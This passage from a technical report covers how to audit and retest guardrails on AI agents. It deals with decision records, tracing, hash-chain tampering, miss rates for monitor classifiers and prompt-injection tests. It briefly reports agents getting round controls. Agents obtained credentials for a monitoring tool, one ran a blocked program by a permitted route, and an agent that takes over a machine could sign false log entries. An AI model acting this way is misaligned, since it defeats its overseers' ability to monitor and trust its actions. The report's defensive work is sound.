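| Trace and step | Trace 7f3a, step 14; retry of step 11 | Finds the rest of the run, including the blocked attempt |
| Agent and requester | Mail agent 3.2, for employee 2207 | Starts the chain of responsibility |
| Action | Send email, tool call 58 | Identifies the exact call |
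| Arguments | Keyed hashes of the recipient and text; outside recipient: yes; customer data: yes | Allows checks without exposing the email |
| Policy | MAIL-OUT, version 7 | Identifies the rule in force |
| Classifier | Leak check 2.3, instructions 9 | Allows someone to repeat the check |
| Score and threshold | 0.71; hold at 0.60 or above | Explains why the guardrail held the email |
| Outcome | Held, then released | Separates the guardrail's decision from the manager's |
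| Approver | Employee 1140; hash of the screen shown, with a reference to an encrypted copy | Shows who decided and on what information |
| Time | Held 09:14:07 UTC; approved 09:21:40 UTC | Puts events in order |
| Effect | Mail server accepted message 91c2 at 09:21:43 UTC | Confirms what happened outside the agent |

Keyed hashes let an auditor check whether two values are equal, but nothing else. An auditor cannot tell from a hashed address whether the recipient works outside the company, or from a hashed order total whether the order exceeds EUR 5,000. The guardrail has to determine such facts before it hashes the values, and store the results in readable form.

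Derived answers in the record can be wrong. For example, "Customer data: no" may mean only that a classifier failed to recognise an account number. In their survey of agent traces, Wang and colleagues treat how a record was produced as a separate attribute from its protection against modification. A record that is fully protected can still contain the classifier's mistake, so it should name the software that supplied each derived answer.

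The record should include the threshold and the classifier's version with the score, since a new version might give the same email 0.55. If the classifier is built on a language model, the version should also cover its instructions, because their wording affects the verdict.

An approver's name alone proves little about oversight, because the approval screen may not have shown, for example, that an email contained customer data. The company therefore has to keep a copy of the screen as the approver saw it. A hash can confirm that the copy is the right one, but it can't recreate the screen.

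The guardrail cannot fill in all these fields at once. It should write one entry when it decides, another when the manager answers and a third when the effect is known, instead of updating a single row. The first entry has to be in storage before the tool runs. If the software then crashes, the auditor finds a decision with no recorded effect and knows to check the mail server. If the software wrote its only entry after the tool ran, a crash could leave a sent email with no record.

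### Linking the record to the trace

Many companies collect traces with OpenTelemetry, an open standard for reporting what software is doing. Its basic unit is the span, a timed entry for one operation. All spans in a run share a trace identifier, and each span can include the identifier of the span that started it, so software can display the run as a tree. If the decision record includes the same identifiers, an auditor can use them to find the run behind a decision and the decisions made in a run.

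OpenTelemetry also publishes conventions that give generative AI fields common names. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has fields for the agent's identifier, the agent's version and the conversation. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a span for each tool execution, with the tool's name and the call's identifier. If the software opens this span only when the tool starts, a blocked call leaves no span, so the software should open it before the guardrail's check.

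OpenTelemetry's default settings omit much of what an auditor needs. Recording a tool's arguments and results is optional, and software that follows the conventions should not capture prompts and replies unless the user turns this on, because they are often large and sensitive. With these defaults, the trace would show that the mail agent queried the database but not which customer it looked up. For production systems that handle sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content elsewhere, with its own access controls, and putting a reference to it in the span. This fits well with keeping encrypted originals apart from the everyday log.

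Sampling can also break the link between a decision record and its trace. Companies often keep only some of their traces to save money. If a company keeps one run in ten, nine out of ten decision records refer to a trace that no longer exists. The software may choose whether to keep a run when it starts, before anyone knows whether the guardrail will block something. The safest choice is to keep the trace of every run by an agent that can take irreversible actions.

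The conventions are also unfinished. OpenTelemetry's notice *Moved* confirms that the generative AI conventions now have their own repository. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), a post for TrueFoundry, dates the move to June 2026 and reports that on 21 August the new repository was still marked "Development" and had no official release. Field names may therefore change, so a company should record which version of the conventions its software used.

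The list of operations published before the move includes running a tool and invoking an agent, but not making a guardrail decision. The newer conventions include an event for an evaluator's score, label and explanation, which could carry a classifier's result. The post describes this event as a way to report qualities such as relevance and correctness. An auditor would still need the policy, the threshold and the action that followed.

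Vendors have added their own fields in the meantime. Microsoft provides software that writes a span for each guardrail check and places it under the model or tool call that the check protects. NVIDIA's open-source toolkit, NeMo Guardrails, also writes a span for each check and marks the span if the check blocked the request.

Microsoft's *Interface GuardrailFinding* defines how to describe each problem that a check finds. It has fields for the policy's identifier, name and version, the decision and a risk score, but only the risk's category and severity are required. Software can follow the definition without recording the policy version, which may leave an auditor unable to tell which threshold applied. The definition also has no fields for the classifier's version, its threshold or the approver, so a company has to add them.

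Microsoft's example code has another weakness. It sets the decision to "allow" before the check runs and changes it to "deny" afterwards. If the check crashes, the span could be left with "allow" for an action the guardrail never judged. A starting value that means "not yet decided" would avoid this.

Even a complete trace shows only the order of events and how they are connected. Wang and colleagues point out in their survey that a tool's result can influence a decision without justifying it. The mail agent may have read a customer's file just before writing the email, but the auditor still has to compare the two to find out which parts of the email came from the file.

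### A hash chain with three entries

A hash chain makes each entry's hash depend on the previous one:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ),

where eₙ is the new entry and H is the hash function. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, whose results can have 78 digits. A toy version is easier to follow. Give the text of each entry a number, add 17 times the previous hash, and keep the last three digits.

| Entry | Number | Calculation | Hash |
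|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The guardrail holds the email | 412 | 17 × 0 + 412 = 412 | 412 |
| 2. The manager refuses it | 87 | 17 × 412 + 87 = 7,091 | 091 |
| 3. The email goes out anyway | 655 | 17 × 91 + 655 = 2,202 | 202 |

Suppose someone later changes "refuses" to "approves", which changes the number of entry 2 to 88. The entry's hash should now be 092, but the log has 091, so the change is visible. If the person also corrects that hash, the third hash should be 219 (17 × 92 + 655 = 2,219), but the log still has 202. Deleting entry 2 would also be visible, because the third hash should then be 659.

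The person can avoid detection by recalculating everything from the second entry onwards. The chain then ends in 219 and is consistent, so only someone who had noted the old ending, 202, could tell that anything had changed. Recalculating the chain works just as well with SHA-256. SHA-256 is stronger than the toy version because nobody knows a practical way to find a different entry with the same hash, whereas in the toy version 1,087 gives the same result as 87.

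Someone can delete the end of the chain without recalculating any hashes. Without the third entry, the chain ends in 091, every remaining hash is correct, and the email appears never to have been sent. A chain also can't reveal an action that the guardrail never logged. In 2025, for example, the security researcher Zack Korman reported that Microsoft 365 Copilot could summarise a file without leaving the usual entry in the company's audit log. And a chain can't expose a dishonest writer who recorded "approves" in the first place.

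Digital signatures solve part of this. The guardrail signs each entry with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. Someone who can edit the log but doesn't have the private key can no longer rebuild the chain. A separate service should hold the key, because if it is on the same machine as the agent, an agent that takes over the machine may be able to sign false entries. This is a realistic concern, since OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the company's own monitoring tool in July 2026.

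An auditor can detect a rebuilt or shortened hash chain if the system regularly sends its latest hash, for example every minute, to outside storage. Different people administer this storage, and it doesn't allow changes to saved hashes. The altered chain won't match the stored hash unless the changes affect only entries from the last minute.

| What happened | Hash chain alone | Chain with signatures | Chain with its latest hash stored outside |
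|---|---|---|---|
| Someone edited one old entry | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Someone edited an entry and rebuilt the chain | Missed | Detected, unless they had the key | Detected, if the stored hash covers the entry |
| Someone cut off the end | Missed | Missed | Detected, up to the last stored hash |
| An action left no entry | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| The writer recorded something false | Missed | Missed, but the signature shows whose key signed it | Missed |

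The last two problems require evidence from another system. In the email case, the auditor could compare the log with the mail server's list of sent messages and ask the manager about the approval. Numbering the attempts inside the agent's software can also help, because a jump from attempt 11 to attempt 13 shows that a record is missing.

The four levels in Nian and colleagues' framework don't account for who controls the log. An append-only log is at level 1, and a hash chain is at level 2. But if the team that runs the agent can rebuild its own hash chain, an append-only log run by another organisation may be better evidence. An evaluator should report the level and which people and programs can write to the log and use its keys.

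Protection also has to start when the software writes the entry. Nian and colleagues note that signing an old log protects it only from then on, because someone may already have altered it. If a company expects to delete personal data, the hash chain should cover the encrypted text, so that the company can delete the data by destroying the key without breaking any hashes.

An evaluator can test all of this on a copy of the log by editing an entry, deleting the last ten entries, and rebuilding the chain, running the company's verification tool after each change. The tool should raise an error every time. The evaluator should also record how long the check takes, because a daily check is impractical if each run takes two days.

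### What good records cost

Nian and colleagues use Aegis, a guardrail some of them developed, to show that such records are practical. Aegis checks each tool call before it runs, can hold a call for a person to review, and writes signed, hash-chained records. In a test of 1,000 consecutive calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, with no more than 14.7 milliseconds for 95% of calls and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99%. A language model often takes between one and 30 seconds to answer, so users would hardly notice the delay.

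The timed steps included extracting the text of the call, a network round trip, classification and the policy check. The paper doesn't list writing or signing the record among them, although its abstract gives 8.3 milliseconds as the delay from both the checks and the records. Signing normally takes well under a millisecond. Waiting for an outside store to confirm an entry could take much longer, so a company should measure the delay with its own storage switched on.

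Aegis blocked all 48 prepared attacks and wrongly stopped six of 500 harmless calls, a false-block rate of 1.2%. With only 48 attacks, the result is consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 7%. These tests measured how well Aegis blocks calls, but the paper reports no attempt to alter Aegis's records. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet done a complete audit on a single system. They also rate Aegis as only partly meeting the condition on responsibility, because it records which component made a call but not the full chain of agents that led to it.

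It is unclear how many agents keep adequate records today. Nian and colleagues scanned six well-known open-source agent projects with their own tool and found 617 security problems, 269 of them critical. They treat these as indirect evidence, reasoning that software with basic security flaws is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. That seems reasonable, but the number may be inflated, because a later version of the tool classified 615 of its 680 findings for another project, OpenClaw, as likely false alarms. Neither scan tested whether an auditor could reconstruct a run.

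### What an auditor can recover without logs

Sometimes the logs are gone or were never attached. A worker may paste an agent's reply into a ticket, which strips out every identifier, or several companies may each hold part of a trace. To test what survives, Nian and colleagues used implicit execution tracing, a method that slightly shifts each agent's choice of words in a pattern set by a secret key. Someone with the register of keys can later look for these patterns in the finished text.

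In the experiment, groups of four to six agents wrote a text together, working in a chain, around a central agent or in a tree-shaped hierarchy. The method attributed 82% to 87% of the tokens (words or parts of words) to the right agent. The passages it identified overlapped with the true ones by 81% to 84%. It also reconstructed the order of the agents' passages, with a similarity to the true order of 0.91 to 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match.

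In a separate test that removed all agent identifiers, the method scored only 22% to 24% on attribution to the right agent, compared with 0% to 4% for other methods. If the score is the share of passages matched to the right agent, it is no better than chance, since random guessing among four to six agents would be right 17% to 25% of the time. But the other methods scored well below chance, which suggests a stricter measure. Nian and colleagues leave the details to a separate paper on the method.

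In the email case, the method could at best suggest which agent wrote the sentence with the customer data. It could not show which records the agent had read or whether the manager approved the email. Nian and colleagues accept that it cannot check policies or repair altered logs. The company must also install it before the run, because the pattern has to be in the text from the beginning. A company that can plan that far ahead should set up proper logs first.

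### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and help both the provider that sells the system and the company that uses it monitor how it operates. For most systems, the article does not list the fields to record.

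The exception is remote biometric identification, where the logs must contain at least the start and end of each use, the database that the system searched, the input that led to a match and the identity of the people who verified the result. These fields would let an auditor check whether two people verified the result, as Article 14 requires.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatic logs under their control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of companies that use the systems. The retention period must suit the system's purpose and last at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Data protection law is the main example, so the six-month minimum doesn't override the limits in the GDPR. Banks and other financial institutions keep these logs as part of the records that financial law already requires.

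These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for most high-risk uses in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Guidance that six national cyber agencies issued in May 2026 is advice and does not change these dates or periods.

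None of the three articles mentions hash chains or signatures. A company could keep an editable log for six months and still be unable to prove what its system did. The minimum period may also be too short. An applicant rejected in January may not complain until August, after a company that keeps logs for six months has deleted them.

The words "under their control" matter to companies that rent an agent from a vendor. The vendor may hold the only copy of the decision records and show the customer only a dashboard summary. Before signing, the customer should ask for the full records of one test run, including a blocked action and an approval, and have its own auditor try to reach a verdict from them.

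## Why a changed guardrail must be tested again

A decision record names the guardrail's version because another version might have decided differently, and test results depend on the version for the same reason. Anthropic published a 17% miss rate for auto mode in March 2026, but that figure no longer described the product by August, because Anthropic had given the classifier new rules and more information about each action.

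### Apollo's retest of auto mode

In a two-week pilot, the British AI safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and checked whether auto mode's classifier blocked them. According to Anthropic, Apollo then gave it recommendations and a set of attacks that had succeeded. Anthropic hardened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it contains uncommitted work. Apollo retested the classifier on a different set of attacks that Anthropic never saw.

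On that set, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, but it also missed about 2% of the attacks that the old version had caught. These new misses are regressions, which are cases that a guardrail handled correctly before a change and handles wrongly after it.

Let m be the old miss rate, r the share of old misses that the new version catches, and q the share of old catches that it loses. Then

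new miss rate = m(1 − r) + (1 − m)q.

Anthropic gives a miss rate of 12% before the change. With m = 0.12, r = 0.5 and q = 0.02, 1,000 attacks would turn out like this:

| | New version catches | New version misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version caught | 862 | 18 | 880 |
| Old version missed | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Total | 922 | 78 | 1,000 |

The new version gains 60 catches and loses about 18, so the miss rate falls to 7.8%. Anthropic reports 7%, probably mainly because its 12% and 7% figures combine the held-out set with the attacks Apollo had shared. Anthropic could tune the classifier on the shared attacks, so it may have fixed more than half of those misses. Rounding could also explain the gap, since an r of 0.54 would give 7.3%, which rounds to 7%. A buyer would learn more from the miss rate on the held-out set alone, which Anthropic does not report. Anthropic also warns that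 the 7% does not apply to real traffic, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

A change like this one helps only if the guardrail's miss rate m beforehand was above q ÷ (r + q), which is 3.8% here. If the classifier had missed only 2% of attacks before the change, the same r and q would have raised its miss rate to about 3%. Regressions therefore matter more as a guardrail's miss rate falls.

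A held-out set also wears out once the developer learns which attacks succeeded, so the next retest needs a new one.

### Comparing the same cases

Evaluators should run both versions on the same cases and compare the verdicts one by one. The totals alone would show 42 fewer misses and hide the 18 regressions. Both versions give the same verdict on 922 of the 1,000 attacks in the example, so only the other 78 help to decide which version is better. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, uses just those:

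(60 − 18)² ÷ (60 + 18) = 22.6

If the two versions were equally good, this value would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so the improvement is very unlikely to be chance. With 100 attacks and the same rates, there would be about six new catches and two regressions, which gives a value of 2.0. Two equally good versions would differ by at least that much 29% of the time. Anthropic does not report how many attacks Apollo used, so readers cannot do this calculation for the real result.

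Some verdicts may change for reasons unrelated to the update, because a classifier built on a language model can judge the same action differently each time. An evaluator can measure this variation by running the old version twice on the same actions. If the second run misses 1% of the actions the first run caught, about nine of the 18 regressions could be noise.

The comparison also needs a fixed definition of a catch. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) discusses whether a monitor should step in when an agent introduces a risky change or only when the agent runs or publishes it. If an update moves the block to the later step, a test that scores each step separately will record a regression even though the attack still fails. A better test scores the whole attack and counts it as caught if the guardrail stops it before any harm occurs.

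### Rerunning the harmless cases

Anthropic does not report a false-block rate for the hardened classifier, and the changes could have raised or lowered it. Uploading code to a private repository may be routine, while uploading the same code to a public one may be a leak. A classifier with information about the destination could stop blocking the routine uploads, but new rules could also cause it to block other legitimate actions.

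Suppose again that 10 of 10,000 calls are dangerous. Cutting the miss rate from 12% to 7% would stop an average of 0.5 more dangerous calls. If the false-block rate also rose from 0.4% to 0.5%, the classifier would stop about ten more harmless calls. A retest that used only attacks would not detect those extra false blocks.

Counting blocks doesn't show whether a guardrail works either. Anthropic reports that at one customer, the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a block. It cites this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but the figure would be the same if every block had been a mistake.

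OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a feature of the company's coding agent, Codex, in which a separate reviewer agent replaces the person who approves requests to leave the sandbox. OpenAI uses synthetic cases to test whether the reviewer catches dangerous actions, because its own traffic contains too few of them, and uses real traffic to measure how often the reviewer approves requests. The reviewer denied 90.3% of the synthetic cases in which an agent overreached. On real traffic, it approved 99.1% of the requests that reached it. Including actions that stayed inside the sandbox, 99.93% of all actions went ahead.

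The two approval rates together imply that about 8% of actions reached the reviewer. If an update doubled that share and the reviewer refused requests at the same rate, the 99.1% approval rate would not change, but users would see twice as many refusals. A retest should therefore report both rates.

The extra context may also have side effects. Anthropic originally withheld tool results from the classifier to protect it from planted instructions, and Apollo Research warns that giving a monitor too much information increases the risk from such instructions, as well as cost and delay. An update that adds context therefore needs new tests of speed and resistance to planted instructions, even if it was meant only to reduce misses.

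### What zero successes can prove

Anthropic also commissioned a test of prompt injection, in which text planted in a web page or file is meant to steer an agent away from the user's instructions. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each against each of three Claude models in auto mode. None of the 720 attempts per model succeeded.

A test with no successful attacks only puts an upper bound on the attack success rate. At 95% confidence, that bound is roughly 3 ÷ n for n independent attempts, or 0.4% for 720. But the 720 attempts were 72 scenarios run ten times each, and the runs of each scenario repeated the same attack. If all ten runs of a scenario were bound to end the same way, the test produced only 72 independent results, and the upper bound is about 4%.

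Results from another benchmark suggest that repeated attempts add information, but less than the same number of independent attempts would. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a success rate against Claude Opus 5 of 0.2% on one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the second figure would be 3.0% (1 − 0.998¹⁵). A cautious buyer should use the 4% figure.

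Neither bound applies to an attacker who adapts to the current version. Trajectory Labs had optimised its attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not part of the test.

The zero result is also weak evidence that auto mode stops attacks, because the models resisted nearly every attack without it. With all permission checks off, attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average, which matches two successes in 2,160 attempts.

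The same evaluation is better evidence that OpenAI's guardrail helps. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded in 137 of 720 attempts (19.03%) with full access and 42 of 720 (5.83%) with Auto-review. Part of that drop may come from the sandbox, which stays on under Auto-review.

For that comparison, Trajectory Labs tested the versions that were public on 17 July 2026. When Anthropic published the results on 7 August, it noted that they could change because OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review the week before.

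### Which changes call for which tests

Rerunning every test after every change would be too slow for a company that edits its rules weekly. The table lists common changes and, for each, the tests whose earlier results may no longer hold.

| What changed | What could go wrong | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A rule | The code no longer matches the written policy, or takes too long to run | Cases on both sides of the limit; harmless cases; speed and processor use under load |
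| A threshold | Misses fall but false blocks rise, or the reverse | Both error rates; approvals and alerts per person |
| The classifier or its instructions | Any verdict may change | All labelled cases, paired with the old version; new held-out cases; speed |
| The agent's model | The agent attempts different actions and reacts differently to blocks | Whole runs with the new model |
| Tools or permissions | An action takes a route without a check | Coverage for each rule; an updated list of what each tool can do |
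| A redaction pattern | Data leaks, or the redactor damages text that another check needs | Leaking documents; harmless terms; checks that read the redacted text |
| The approval screen | Reviewers overlook what they used to notice | Planted requests, both dangerous and harmless; changes made after approval |
| The log format | An auditor can no longer settle a rule, or an alert stops working | A compliant and a forbidden action, judged from the log alone; an alert drill; the check for alterations |

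A new threshold is the easiest change to test. If the company stored the classifier's scores, it can recalculate both error rates without running the classifier again.

The need to retest is easier to overlook when the agent's model changes, because the guardrail itself stays the same. In Cartagena and Teixeira's experiment, the same rules had a false-block rate of zero with one model and 14.2% with another. When the agent gets new tools, some of its actions may no longer go through a check, and *guardscope* was built to test for this.

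Some changes come without notice, as the Copilot fault did, so a company that rents its guardrail could run the same few dozen test cases every day and investigate whenever a verdict changes. Apollo Research expects to start new test campaigns when a developer releases a new monitor version or when the monitored models become riskier.

### Whether results carry over to another agent

A company may want to reuse a test result when it installs the same kind of control in another agent, but the result may not apply there. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps, but noted that its August test data applied specifically to Claude Code.

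In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how much a control's effect depends on the harness. They ran one model, GLM-5.2, in six coding agents and gave it 23 programming tasks in environments that also contained malicious material. They ran each agent with a given control on and off, keeping the other settings fixed. Separate programs checked whether the legitimate work was done and whether the attacker's intended effects occurred.

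The table shows the share of these attack effects that occurred under two common controls. A path restriction limits which files the agent can reach or change. A command allowlist lets the agent run listed commands and either blocks the rest or requires approval for them.

| Coding agent | Path restriction: off | Path restriction: on | Command allowlist: off | Command allowlist: on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
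| Codex CLI | 100% | 0% | 95% | 80% |
| gptme | 90% | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| Claude Code | 97.5% | 97.5% | 100% | 23% |
| Qwen Code | 92.5% | 90% | 93% | 18% |

The path restriction stopped every attack effect in Codex CLI and none in Claude Code, while the allowlist had nearly the opposite pattern. Averaged over all agents, each control produced a drop of 48 percentage points, so a buyer who saw only that average would have learned little about any one agent. In one Qwen Code run, the allowlist blocked a forbidden program, but the agent then ran it by a permitted route.

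Results varied as much when a model approved the actions. Zhu and colleagues had the same reviewer model, Qwen3.8-27B, judge permission requests in all six agents. In Codex CLI, 82% of the attack effects occurred, compared with none in Qwen Code. The agents probably sent the reviewer different shares of their actions. Stricter control also hindered legitimate work, with Qwen Code passing only half of the checks on that work and Codex CLI passing 95%.

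Another control marks a project as untrusted. With this control on, Gemini CLI refused to start in all 40 runs, so attack effects fell from 73% to zero, but no work was completed. Turning off network access across all six agents reduced attack effects from 57.1% to 0.8%, but the share of legitimate checks passed fell from 90.9% to 66.4%, mostly because the tasks needed the network.

The path restriction percentages come from only four tasks, each run ten times, so they have the same weakness as Trajectory Labs' repeated scenarios. The services were simulated, and another model might attempt different actions. Still, the difference between 0% and 97.5% is too large to blame on chance. Zhu and colleagues recommend repeating such tests after any change to permissions or to how the harness routes tool calls. They also want vendors to display the settings in force, because about half of the controls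 they confirmed in 40 products are off by default.

### Cloudflare's firewall outages

Website firewalls are much older than guardrails for AI agents, and their failures show what tests can miss when they check only whether the right requests are blocked or allowed. Cloudflare handles traffic between websites and their visitors, and its firewall checks each request against thousands of rules. On 2 July 2019, an engineer released a small rule change at 13:42 UTC. *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019) reports that the change had passed a large collection of tests, using both requests the firewall should block and requests it should allow.

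None of the tests measured processor use. The new rule used so much processor time that it overloaded servers worldwide, and Cloudflare lost about 80% of its traffic. Customers' websites were unavailable for 27 minutes before engineers switched the firewall off, and the sites then ran without it for 45 minutes until engineers restored it.

The new rule was in observe-only mode, so it could not block anything, but the servers still ran it on real traffic. A safeguard against excessive processor use might have prevented the outage, but engineers had removed it by mistake some weeks earlier while rewriting the firewall to use less computing power. Tests of what the firewall blocked and allowed could not have detected that the safeguard was missing.

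Cloudflare already released its software in stages but exempted firewall rules so that it could respond quickly to new attacks. Graham-Cumming counted 476 requests over 60 days to change the rules, about one every three hours. After the outage, Cloudflare planned to release these changes in stages too, except when responding to attacks already under way.

A second failure shows that a release can go wrong at a step that looks unimportant. On 5 December 2025, according to Cloudflare (2025), engineers were increasing how much of each request the firewall could inspect, to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in widely used web software. They released that change gradually, but when they noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size, they turned the tool off through a system that updates every server within seconds.

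Turning it off triggered a programming error that had gone unnoticed for years. Websites that accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's traffic failed for 25 minutes. The engineers had followed the standard procedure for this kill switch, which had worked in earlier incidents, but nobody had used the switch on that type of rule before. A company should test its kill switch on every type of rule it has.

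Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) links this outage to a longer one in November, which began with an automatic update to a bot-detection classifier. In both cases, a faulty setting reached the whole network in seconds. The company decided to release settings the way it releases software, in stages, with health measurements and automatic rollback. Cloudflare has since reported that this work is complete.

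The plan also changes how a component handles a faulty file. The component should fall back to settings known to work or let traffic through. Letting traffic through, or failing open, may suit a website, but a purchasing agent should go back to the last working rules.

### Replaying stored traces

A company can test a new version of a guardrail on recorded traffic before release. Replay software gives the new version each recorded action, along with the data the old version had at the time, and compares the two verdicts. The software doesn't execute the actions, so even payments can be replayed safely. People then have to label only the actions whose verdict changed. If 0.5% of 10,000 verdicts change, they review 50 actions.

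Stored traces can be replayed through a changed guardrail only if they contain everything the guardrail reads. A classifier cannot classify an email from its keyed hash, so replay requires the encrypted originals, and a company that deletes those after 90 days can replay only the last 90 days. Replay also requires the old supplier list and the spending totals as they stood before each order.

Replay has a more basic limit: a stored trace can't show what would have happened after a different decision. Suppose the old version allowed an order and the new one blocks it. The trace continues with the supplier's confirmation, which the agent would never have received. The agent might have chosen another supplier, asked the manager or given up. If the new version allows a call that the old one blocked, the trace contains no result for that call.

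Everything in a run after the first changed decision is therefore poor evidence about the new version. If each decision has an independent 1% chance of changing and a run has 40 calls, about a third of runs contain at least one changed decision (1 − 0.99⁴⁰ = 33%). An evaluator can restart those runs from the changed step in a sandbox with simulated tools. The agent may continue differently each time, so one restart per run isn't enough.

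*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a framework for evaluating AI advice to operators of industrial plants, separates these two kinds of variation. Its checks give the same verdict every time if the record of the proposed action and the versions of the evaluator, plant description and simulator stay fixed. The paper recommends measuring separately how much the model's advice varies between runs. Replaying stored actions cannot test a new agent model, because those actions all came from the old one.

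### Observe-only trials and staged release

In an observe-only trial, the new version checks live actions and logs its results, but only the old version's decisions take effect. The trial covers current tools and requests, which stored traces may not include. Like replay, it can't show how the agent would react to the new version's decisions. Given Cloudflare's experience in 2019, a company should also give the new version its own time limit and computing resources so that it can't slow down the old one.

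A staged release puts the new guardrail version into effect for a small group first. Graham-Cumming describes four stages for Cloudflare's software: the company's own employees, a small group of non-paying customers, three test locations with all types of customers, and the whole network. For the purchasing agent, the release could start with one warehouse. Each run should use the same guardrail version throughout. Otherwise the agent could retry a blocked order and have it judged by different rules.

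The size of each release stage determines which problems it can reveal. If the false-block rate doubled from 0.4% to 0.8%, a stage with 1,000 calls would contain about four extra blocks, which could easily be chance. A stage with 10,000 calls would contain about 40 extra, which would be hard to overlook. But if only 10 of those 10,000 calls are dangerous, there are only ten chances to notice a miss. Staged release is good at finding false blocks, crashes and delays, but misses have to be found by testing the guardrail with prepared attacks before the release begins.

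The company should decide in advance which results will trigger a rollback to the previous version. It should store the old rules, threshold, classifier and instructions together so that it can restore them immediately. Cloudflare's rollback plan in 2019 required two complete builds of the firewall, which took too long. A customer who rents a classifier should ask how long the vendor keeps old versions available, because rollback is impossible once they are gone. After a rollback, the guardrail should recheck any orders still waiting for approval, since the withdrawn version may have held or released them under different rules.

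### Failures that an average cannot offset

Someone still has to decide whether the test results are good enough to release the new version. Misra and colleagues use a rule that prevents a high average from hiding a serious failure. In ADMITBench, a proposed action must pass five hard checks, which cover the completeness of the record, the evidence, the understanding of the hazard, permission and physical consequences. If it fails any of them, it receives no score. If it passes them all, its score is

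A = 0.15s₁ + 0.15s₂ + 0.20s₃ + 0.30s₄ + 0.20s₅,

where s₁ to s₄ grade the quality of the evidence, hazard understanding, permission and consequences, and s₅ grades how useful the action is.

An action that exceeds the agent's authority but is perfect in every other way would score 0.80 under a plain weighted average and rank above a permitted action that scores 0.75. ADMITBench does not rank the unauthorized action.

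However, leaving out failures can make the average look better than it should. If 95 actions average 0.90 and five others fail a hard check, the average of the scored actions is still 0.90, so the number of failures has to appear beside it. Misra and colleagues want failed checks to be the main result and the average secondary. Their white paper reports no results for any model, and the released cases do not include a held-out set.

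A company can list cases that a changed guardrail must never miss, such as a payment to a barred supplier. If the new version misses a listed case that the old one caught, the company holds back the release, even if total misses have fallen. The drawback is that the old version stays in use and continues to miss attacks that the new one would catch.

Until engineers fix the regression, the company could run both versions and block any action that either would block. In the example based on Apollo's retest, only the 60 attacks that both versions miss would get through, a miss rate of 6%, which is lower than that of either version alone. If each version wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, the two together could wrongly block up to 0.8%, so this arrangement suits payments and deletions better than routine commands.
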